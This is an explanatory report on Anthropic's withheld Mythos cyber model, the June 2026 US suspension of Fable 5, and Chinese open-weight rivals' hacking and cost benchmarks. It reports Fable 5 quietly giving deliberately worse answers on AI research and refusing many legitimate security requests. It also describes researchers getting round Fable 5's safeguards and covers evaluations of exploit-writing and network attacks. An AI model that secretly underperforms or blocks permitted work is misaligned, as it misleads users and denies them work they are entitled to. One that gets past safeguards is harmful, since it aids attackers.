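The shortage was real. Claude had a large outage on the day of the announcement, and Amodei later said that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year but grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter. Mythos Preview was also expensive, at five times the price of Opus. Opus cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible if they'd developed Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The higher price may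 reflect a high running cost, or just what customers were willing to pay.

A shortage of capacity could explain why Anthropic limited access, but not why it chose these organisations. A company short of capacity would normally raise its price or sell to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead offered $100 million of free use and chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the members it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

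Amodei has also said that withholding the model hurt Anthropic commercially, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway, it gave up few sales by withholding the model, though the danger could still have been real.

Anthropic clearly also gained publicity. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology commentator, read the announcement partly as preparation for selling shares to the public. On this reading, Anthropic was setting a new, higher price range while advertising exactly how strong its unavailable model was. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who see the company's warnings as marketing, particularly since Anthropic released a public version only two months later.

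AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its network simulation, which suggests that the warnings were more than marketing. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having a real reason for caution and also profiting from it, but nothing the company has published shows how much each motive influenced its decision.

### Chinese reactions, and those left outside

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected reactions from China, where Claude is officially unavailable. Some people there call it "anti-China AI" because Amodei supports export controls. Many Chinese programmers still like Claude Code, and few commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. ChinaTalk describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. A writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the decision to withhold the model and called it a high-stakes bet on Anthropic's idea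 of responsible AI.

Founder Park, a sister publication, was more suspicious. It imagined Amodei warning the world of dangerous hackers, then collecting "protection money" from companies and ranking them by how much they paid and how far they agreed with Anthropic's values. It also argued, more seriously, that withholding the best models from the public would help the leading laboratory stay ahead, because followers couldn't distil those models or study how they solve problems. Sacks and other critics of safety limits expect the opposite. The argument is weaker if followers can make the same progress through their own research.

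All 11 partners named at Glasswing's launch were American, and Chinese companies had no official way to get the model. ChinaTalk concludes that the programme put China at a disadvantage. Some of the benefit reached outsiders, since a repaired browser or operating system is safer for everyone who installs the update. But a hospital in Jakarta or a bank in Chengdu also runs software of its own that no Glasswing member has reason to scan. The LessWrong post also raises concerns about people who build applications by describing them to an AI and who have neither security training nor an IT department.

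Outsiders could still search their code with public models. But Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had given about 200 organisations access.

### How access widened

Anthropic had only just admitted most of those 200. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It said at the time that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

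In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. This was surprisingly soon, given what the company had said days earlier. It probably moved quickly by accepting cruder safeguards than it had hoped for. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 refuses requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or passes them to a less capable model. This keeps dangerous help from attackers but also turns away many honest security workers.

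Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers on some AI research without notifying the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic changed the model to notify users when it refuses a request or passes it on. A suspension of Anthropic's models also interrupted access in June.

The public release came before patching had caught up. In late May, Anthropic knew of fewer than 100 patches for the open-source flaws it had reported. It had tied general access to safeguards rather than to patching, so defenders' head start now lasted only as long as those safeguards held and no rival offered the same capabilities without them.

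Anthropic expanded a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security workers whose requests Fable 5 blocked. Since 6 October 2026, qualifying professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which block fewer requests and offer a choice of models that includes Claude Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level.

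## GLM-5.2 and the suspension of Anthropic's models, June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it went on public sale. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter cited national security without detailing the concern.

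Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its older models kept working. The next day, Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
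| 13 June | Z.ai gives paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights under the MIT licence |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and those for GLM-5.2 come from Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

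The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, the government cut off Anthropic's customers to contain an ability already available in a model anyone could download, which supports the critics' claim that restriction adds little safety. But this finding comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Officials may also have worried more about what else the method could unlock than about those flaws. Anthropic says the method unlocked nothing that only a Mythos-class model can do.

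To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to future models for pre-release testing.

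Security may not have been the only motive. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic on national security grounds after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* calls the outcome a fragile truce.

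### How the shutdown differs from a staged release

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone before the government withdrew it, so its suspension did not result from the company's own caution. The columnist Thorbecke, in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, describes the "botched rollout" of the two models as an advertisement for Chinese developers.

The June order cut off existing users overnight, based on their nationality rather than on what they might do with the model. A company that never had Mythos Preview couldn't build a product on it and then suddenly lose that product. A laboratory that starts with a few users and gradually adds more doesn't create that risk. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence about whether laboratories lose customers by releasing models in stages.

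The suspension is better evidence about one style of regulation, in which officials act before companies and governments have agreed how to judge the seriousness of a safeguard bypass. The suspension order came only ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Anthropic argued that treating every company this way would essentially halt all new releases, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that users can never get around. The company still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A critic of regulation could answer that officials would use that power as they did in this case.

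The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. With such checks, a company could obey the next order without disconnecting Americans, which would reduce the pressure on Washington to reverse it. Foreign buyers would then have more reason to worry. They already had some, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

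### A model that nobody can switch off

Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, called the restrictions "deeply regrettable" and wrote that "Science should be global." He announced that GLM-5.2 would launch to certain users at 5:21, apparently a jab at the time on Anthropic's statement. Z.ai could not have trained a 753-billion-parameter model overnight, so the order could have affected only the launch's timing and advertising. Z.ai's shares rose sharply in Hong Kong the following Monday.

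The promise of reliability holds for anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2, because they can keep running it whatever the US government, the Chinese government or Z.ai later decides. But the file takes up 1.51 terabytes, because each of the 753 billion parameters needs two bytes. CAISI tested a compressed version with one byte per parameter, and even that needs more memory than five Nvidia H200 chips have. A bank can buy a suitable server, but a small software company will probably pay a hosting company to run the model.

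A company that rents GLM-5.2 still depends on a host, but it can switch hosts and keep the same model. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but customers lost it on all of them at once because Anthropic controls the weights. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read, as Fortune (2026) reported at its launch.

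A company that builds on GLM-5.2 can keep using it but may not be able to get later versions. The Hindustan Times reported in July that the Chinese government was considering ways to control foreigners' access to its technology, possibly by restricting overseas downloads of open-weight models. It also reported that some American officials wanted to put the developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models.

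### Finding bugs

Soon after the release, people began to say that GLM-5.2 could find software flaws as well as Mythos could. The claim came from outside Z.ai, which had published no cyber benchmark results for the model. The best-known test was by Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test on one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Suppose a website shows a customer her account at an address ending in 1041. If she changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's account, the site has an IDOR. Automated tools struggle to find these flaws because the problem is a missing check on who is asking, rather than a dangerous command in the code.

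Semgrep scored each system with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the system's alerts that are real flaws, and recall (R) is the share of the real flaws that it finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose some code contains 24 real flaws, and a system raises 20 alerts, 12 of them correct. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is about 55%. A system can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by reporting only the one flaw it is sure about.

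These were the main results:

| Model | Software around the model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own pipeline | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own pipeline | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple tool with a prompt | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Simple tool with a prompt | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Simple tool with a prompt | 17% |

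Semgrep didn't test Mythos, so it is missing from the table. The title is a joke, and the test found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code running with Opus models. The size of that win is unclear, because Semgrep's text gives Claude Code 32%, while its table gives 37% and 28% for different versions of Opus. The two-point lead over Opus 4.6 could easily be luck. Semgrep warns that it ran one task on one dataset once, and that the comparison is not like for like.

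The software around a model made more difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in what Semgrep's writer assumed was Codex and 61% in Semgrep's pipeline, which lists the places where an application receives requests and points the model at them. GLM-5.2 didn't have that help, though its prompt suggested a search strategy and described what IDORs look like. A threefold improvement with the same model is hard to dismiss, even though Semgrep sells tools of this kind and has a commercial interest in the result.

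GLM-5.2 also cost only about 17 cents for each real flaw it found. For a company that wants to check thousands of places in its code, that price may matter more than a few points of F1.

Semgrep later reran its test on one especially complex code repository to check whether models were gaming it. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed* concluded that none of the models it checked were. This result makes the original scores more credible as a measure of IDOR detection, but they still don't measure how well models detect other flaws.

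The security company Graphistry got a similar result on a different set of tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59, the most of any open-weight model and as many as some closed systems, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Claude Opus solved 35 with help from Graphistry's software.

Only one of these reports makes a direct comparison with Mythos. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says researchers found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could both match Mythos at finding bugs with additional prompting. The extra prompts may explain much of this result, because an expert who tells a model where to look and what to look for has already done part of the search. If the finding holds, it applies equally to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling to the public. It would support Schneier's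 view that other models find flaws as well as Mythos Preview does, but it would not show that China had caught up with what made Mythos unusual.

### Building an attack

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could write working exploits, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at that. In tests that supplied a known browser flaw and asked for an exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). eWeek also concluded that the public results didn't show that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at creating exploits or carrying out complete attacks.

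The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it is smaller for some flaws than for others. Breaking into a modern browser can take a long chain of steps, and a model that finds the flaw may fail at the rest. To exploit an IDOR, an attacker only has to change a number. Semgrep's test doesn't measure exploit writing, but it does measure nearly everything an attacker would need to exploit an IDOR, the fourth most common flaw on the list kept by HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws. A cheap model that finds bugs well is therefore already useful for attacking websites with missing access checks.

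In June, attackers didn't seem to be getting much from AI. One researcher told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real use "just aren't that good right now", and that attackers lacked the skill to use the models at scale. The same article, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), reports that Tang predicted Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year.

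In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at writing exploits. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that the model was catching up with the frontier on the IDOR test but had not yet reached it. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that by early October Anthropic had run its own exploit tests and found that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview and had safeguards that were easy to bypass.

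In early June, Anthropic had expected other developers to have models comparable to its own between December 2026 and June 2027. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The forecast wasn't exactly wrong, because GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview but not equal to it, and Anthropic had forecast that many developers would catch up, not just one. But defenders who planned to finish patching by December had less time than they thought.

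Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could take away, but at first it gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once its model was good enough at hacking, the company restricted access in the same way Anthropic had.

### Whether customers switched

Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, so the suspension probably moved little work to Chinese models. More plausibly, it frightened companies into reducing their dependence on American laboratories. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called the episode a "shot across the bow". The Hindustan Times reports that the suspension prompted many companies to examine their dependence and encouraged them to try open-weight models.

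In May, OpenRouter's customers used about as many tokens from the top American laboratories' models as from the top Chinese ones. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, raising the Chinese share of the two groups' combined total from about 50% to about 64%.

The suspension can't explain all of this growth. June's total includes eleven full days before the order, and a monthly figure doesn't show whether the growth came before or after it. GLM-5.2 was a strong new model and would have attracted users in any month. DeepSeek had also announced in May that it was making a 75% discount on its latest model permanent. Its most capable system costs an average of $0.04 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, against $2.75 for Fable 5, and that difference would attract customers even without the suspension.

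The Chinese lead on OpenRouter may also be older than the order. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that in the week of 9 to 15 November, Chinese models ranked first there for the 29th week in a row. That would put the start of the run in the last week of April, more than six weeks before the suspension. People's Daily is a Communist Party newspaper with an interest in the story, but an April start would count against the claim that Washington created the lead. It is compatible with rough equality in May if the lead was small at first, or if the two counts grouped the models differently.

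OpenRouter also handles only a tiny share of the whole market. Its customers used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in that November week, or about 17 trillion a day. People's Daily puts daily use within China at over 500 trillion, roughly 29 times as much. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching models easy, so they probably react faster to a price cut or a scare than a large company with a yearly contract.

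#### Downloads

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the past year, more than any other country's, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). This share compares Chinese open models only with other open models, because Claude and GPT-5.5 are not available to download. A rise in the share therefore wouldn't show that Anthropic was losing customers.

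Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reports more than 10 billion total downloads of Chinese open models, which is more than one for every person alive. Automated systems must account for many of these, because a company's servers may download the same file again each time they start. But a hosting company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The total can't be used to judge the effect of the June order, because Chinese state media gave the same figure of "more than 10 billion" in both July and November.

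#### What companies say and what they pay

There is less evidence from companies themselves. A Mozilla report found that people now widely regard open-weight models as "good enough" for many tasks, though still behind in reasoning and complex work. A company can hold that opinion and still pay for Claude. Mint reports that several companies, including Microsoft, were looking at ways to offer Chinese models on their platforms. This would make it easier for their customers to switch, but it doesn't show that any had.

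Revenue would be a better test, ideally month by month and customer by customer, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes figures in that detail. Token counts are a poor substitute because the prices differ so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every American token in the OpenRouter comparison cost as much to read as Fable 5's and every Chinese token as much as GLM-5.2's:

| | May use | June use | Price per unit | June revenue | Increase since May |
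|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 100 | 167 | $10.00 | $1,670 | $670 |
| Chinese | 100 | 300 | $1.40 | $420 | $280 |

On these assumptions, the American side earns four times as much as the Chinese side in June from a little over half as many tokens, and its revenue also grows by more. The real gap is smaller because customers also buy many American models cheaper than Fable 5. But some Chinese models also cost less than GLM-5.2, and the developer of an open model may earn nothing when an outside host runs it.

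Z.ai's revenue was small relative to the attention it attracted. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. Its market value was about $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and $65 billion in mid-July, over 600 times that revenue. Investors evidently expected Z.ai to gain customers, but the share price is not evidence that it had.

### The argument from sovereignty

Politicians outside the US saw the order as a warning about relying on other countries for technology. It had treated allies and adversaries alike, and the government restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first, while foreign Glasswing partners waited. Indian companies lost access only days after gaining it through Glasswing. A French presidential candidate said that a country that depends on others for technology can "be unplugged overnight", and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it would be wrong not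 to "build out and diversify". Thorbecke, who quotes both, argues that an American lead on benchmarks means nothing if the rest of the world can't use the models.

A government could gain the independence Carney advises by training its own model or running an open-weight one from any country, including the US, so his advice isn't a recommendation to choose Chinese models. Chinese models are attractive because they are strong and free, and some governments had chosen them long before June 2026. Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek, and Singapore had already picked Qwen. The order gave other governments a new reason to do the same.

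The sovereignty argument also appeals to people in China. Another Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, released a bug-finding tool in June that it compared to Mythos. Its chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said that such a "powerful weapon" could not "remain solely in American hands".

The main reply is that customers kept buying closed models. Use of American laboratories' models on OpenRouter rose by two-thirds in June, even though Anthropic's best models were unavailable for more than half the month. Anthropic had struggled since the spring to serve all its customers, so others were waiting to replace any who left. This reply is weak because it compares June with May. The order's effect depends on how much American use would have grown without it, and a fast-growing market can hide a large loss.

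Anthropic has had to compete on price since then. Its latest public model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Cheap Chinese models may be part of the reason, but Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google.

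## Kimi K3, July 2026, and the claim of comparable models at lower cost

Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. K3 came much closer than GLM-5.2 to the best American models and cost about three times as much to use. According to The Business Times' *Chinese startup Moonshot’s powerful new AI model closes gap with US rivals*, Moonshot claimed that K3 outperformed every rival except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It set K3's prices at roughly the level of Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model. Investors took this as bad news for other Chinese developers. Shares in Z.ai fell 30%, their biggest drop since the company listed, though Asian technology shares were falling generally.

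K3 is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's V3, but about four times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Financial Express' *What is Kimi K3?* reports that K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them at a time, or under 2%. It can take in a million tokens at once and always reasons before it answers.

### Who can run it

According to Forkast (2026), Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised at the launch. TechInformed adds that Moonshot used a custom licence, whereas Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version released in October, show that such a licence is aimed at very large operators. These operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while ordinary users can do as they like, as CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) explains. CafeF cites one source that puts the threshold at $20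 million in yearly revenue. If that is right, Moonshot has become stricter since Kimi K2, when it asked large services only for attribution.

The hosts that rent out open models are the companies most likely to pass that threshold, and competition between them helps make these models cheap. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charges $0.18, according to the Hindustan Times. A developer that can demand a share of the hosts' revenue can limit such undercutting.

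Few people can run K3 on their own machines. The K3.1 Pro file is about 1.56 terabytes, and CafeF says the model needs a server with around eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips. K3 has the same number of parameters, so its needs should be similar. The K3.1 Pro file is only slightly larger than GLM-5.2's, although the model has nearly four times as many parameters, because it uses little more than half a byte for each one. Eight H200 chips still don't have enough memory for it, so an eight-chip server would need a newer generation.

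*Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour for each of its GB300 chips, one of Nvidia's recent models. At that rate, a server with eight of them would cost roughly $162,000 to run all year. K3 costs about $0.95 per task through Moonshot's service, so the same money would buy about 170,000 tasks, or 470 a day. A company with less work than that would save money by paying Moonshot, and a smaller company would probably pay more for its chips than a large cloud company does. Either might still buy a server to keep its data private or to protect itself from a shutdown like Fable 5's.

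### How close it came on general work

Moonshot's claim about its overall ranking held up. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own tests, which it combines into a single index, and K3 came third:

| Model | Developer | Index score, July | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
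| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 |

Several of these figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which covers the American models released in the week before K3.

K3 was strongest at practical work. It took first place in a test of automating business software, with 53%, and was second only to Fable 5 in a test of long office projects. It also led the web-interface leaderboard that Sacks seized on, where people choose between two models' work. K3's rating was 1,679 and Fable 5's was 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. The lead is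 real, but a judge who saw only a few pairs of pages might not notice it.

On the hardest mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. But K3 also makes things up more often. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for K2.6.

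Other impressive results come from Moonshot's own demonstrations. The company says that K3 worked alone for 48 hours on a chip design and took two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result that would take a senior researcher one or two weeks. Financial Express also reports that K3 scored 91.2% on a web-research test, a figure that apparently came from Moonshot. These results may all be accurate, but a company chooses which demonstrations to publish and can leave out the failures.

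### The joint British and American tests

General scores can't settle whether K3 matches the models that American laboratories restrict, because they restrict them mainly for their hacking ability. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, the British and American testing bodies released a joint evaluation of that ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the American models that were best at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exploit scores to one decimal place:

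| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development: average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Exploit development: tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Network simulation: average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exploit test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Models get credit for partial progress, and K3 scored 32.2% without ever reaching the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that stage in about half the tasks.

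The network simulation was The Last Ones, which AISI had also used to test Claude Mythos Preview. K3 completed all 32 steps in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models already on sale to the public had also completed the simulation, and the two most reliable succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

K3's one success in ten attempts is hard to interpret. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of sets of ten attempts, so the difference could be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative. If AISI ran both sets of tests under the same conditions, K3, which averaged 17 steps, was about level with Opus 4.6 (16) and well behind Mythos Preview (22).

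That still leaves defenders with little time. Moonshot launched a model that could occasionally complete the same simulation 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and anyone could download it 11 days later. An attacker with K3 could also try repeatedly. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, though failed attempts on a real network might alert defenders.

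#### Safeguards off

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. This was the right way to measure capability, but the public can't buy the models without those safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

The result therefore supports restriction on one point. In July, the American laboratories were withholding a capability that no downloadable model had, so Stoica's argument that comparable capabilities were already free was wrong about advanced exploits. But the American models available to an attacker have safeguards and may refuse his requests, so for some jobs a weaker model that complies, such as K3, would be more useful. The gap between 32.2% and 76.2% overstates K3's disadvantage for an attacker with such a job.

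The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at office work, since American models refuse hacking requests and so wouldn't provide the answers needed to train another model in hacking.

#### What the tests left out

UK AISI / CAISI describe their results as preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than those for other models. The benchmark's 41 tasks all concern one piece of software, so a model could do badly on them and still be good at attacking poorly written websites, as GLM-5.2's results on missing access checks suggest.

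The simulation has the same limits as it had for Mythos Preview, and its designers built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks, of the kind many businesses have, once someone has given it access.

### A third of the price, or a sixty-ninth

No single Chinese model in July 2026 offered both near-equality with the best American model and a very low price, though the claim about cost combines the two. The Hindustan Times, citing Artificial Analysis, puts K3's cost per task at $0.95, while Artificial Analysis's own announcement puts it at $0.94.

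| Model | Points behind Fable 5 | Cost per task | Share of Fable 5's cost | Saving on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | $2.75 | 1 | $0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | $0.95 | about 1/3 | $1,800 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | $0.04 | about 1/69 | $2,710 |

K3 is nearly as good as Fable 5 and costs about a third as much. DeepSeek's model is far behind Fable 5 and costs about 1/69 as much (between 1/79 and 1/61, because the $0.04 figure is rounded). People who say that Chinese models match the frontier at a tiny fraction of the cost are usually combining the quality of a model like K3 with the price of a model like DeepSeek's.

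DeepSeek soon reduced the quality that buyers gave up for a low price. The version of V4 Flash that it released on 31 July scored 50 on the index at about $0.028 a task, according to a chart that Willison describes. It scored ten points below Fable 5 and cost about one hundredth as much per task.

Comparing everything with Fable 5 also exaggerates the Chinese models' price advantage, because Fable 5 was unusually expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher than K3 and cost about ten cents more per task. Among lower-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.1 matched GLM-5.2's score for less money, and Grok 4.5 scored three points higher than GLM-5.2 for a cent less. So in July, a customer who wanted a good model for about 30 cents a task could choose an American one. Only DeepSeek had a clear price advantage over every American company in the table, and its model had the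 lowest score.

### Why the price per token misleads

Developers quote prices per million tokens, but customers pay for finished work. For one task, ignoring discounts for repeated text:

cost = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price)

The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* (2026) reports that the software company Databricks compared models on programming tasks from its own code. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task, about two-thirds of Opus 4.8's $1.94. If Opus 4.8 still cost the $5 and $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus in the spring, GLM-5.2's prices per token were only between a sixth and a quarter of Opus 4.8's.

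The software used to run a model also affects the cost. When Databricks ran Opus 4.8 in a simple tool called Pi instead of Claude Code, the cost fell by about half and the quality hardly changed (85% and 87%). Pi sends the model about a third as much text as Claude Code does. Changing the tool saved Databricks more than replacing Opus with GLM-5.2 did.

American companies can also raise their prices per token without raising the cost of a task by nearly as much. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September. That is two and a half times its price for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on programming tasks Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost only about 15% more per task. (Dividing 2.5 by 3 would suggest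 a lower cost, but tokens come at several prices, so the cost also depends on the mix of tokens used.) SemiAnalysis likewise thought Mythos's high price per token was much less of a burden because the model needed fewer tokens to solve a problem.

Some companies have still saved a lot of money by switching to Chinese models. The Decoder reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending after moving work to GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, even as it used more tokens. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, replaced Claude with DeepSeek's V4 and saved millions. These cases are better evidence of lost American customers than download counts. But the benefit of switching was a lower price, which OpenAI or Anthropic could offer without changing their policy on releasing weights.

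#### Paying for failures

Artificial Analysis averages its costs over the tasks in its index, whether or not the model gets them right. A business has to pay for the failures as well as the successes, and someone has to check the work to tell which is which. If a model succeeds with probability p, each attempt costs c, and each check costs h, the average cost of one good result is

(c + h) ÷ p

This assumes that a failed task can simply be tried again with the same chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time, K3 80% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 50%:

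| Model | Cost per attempt | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 | $3.06 | $8.61 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.95 | $1.19 | $7.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | $0.08 | $10.08 |

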